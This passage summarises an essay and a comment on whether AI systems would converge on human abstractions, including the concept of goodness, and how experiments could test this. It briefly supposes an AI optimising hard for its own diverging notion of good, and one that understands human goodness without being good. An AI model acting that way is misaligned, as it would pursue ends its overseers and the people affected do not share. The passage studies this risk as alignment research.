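Changing the environment cannot distinguish the positions, because all of them allow concepts to differ when the environment does. Changing the agents' goals is more informative, but only if the environment has some structure to learn and the agents are capable by an independent measure. If such agents still formed different concepts, that would be strong evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis. If they formed the same concepts, experimenters could then change the architecture or the senses to see how far the agreement extends.

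### Would AI systems share the human concept of goodness?

Wentworth thinks the question matters for AI safety because people care about things like trees and windows, not about the states of quantum fields. If AI systems share these concepts, researchers could hope to find them inside a network and use them to describe what people value.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the question to goodness. The behaviour of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 has led some people to believe that training can find a general and possibly natural abstraction of good. If they are right, handing important decisions to AI systems would be more likely to turn out well. If the abstraction is convergent only under narrow conditions, the human and AI versions could agree in nearly all ordinary cases but diverge when a system optimises hard for its own version. Similarly, standard image classifiers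 recognise ordinary photographs well but fail on adversarially altered ones. The essay leaves open which possibility is true.

A comment on the essay suggests that human moral instincts evolved because people are intelligent primates who live and cooperate in large groups. Intelligent social insects might therefore have a different concept of good. An AI system that has to predict human text could still learn the human concept, because much of what people write depends on what they consider good. In the same way, player A needs the concept "outer rim" to predict player B. But A has no reason to make the whole rim white, and an AI system that understands what people mean by goodness may have no reason to be good.
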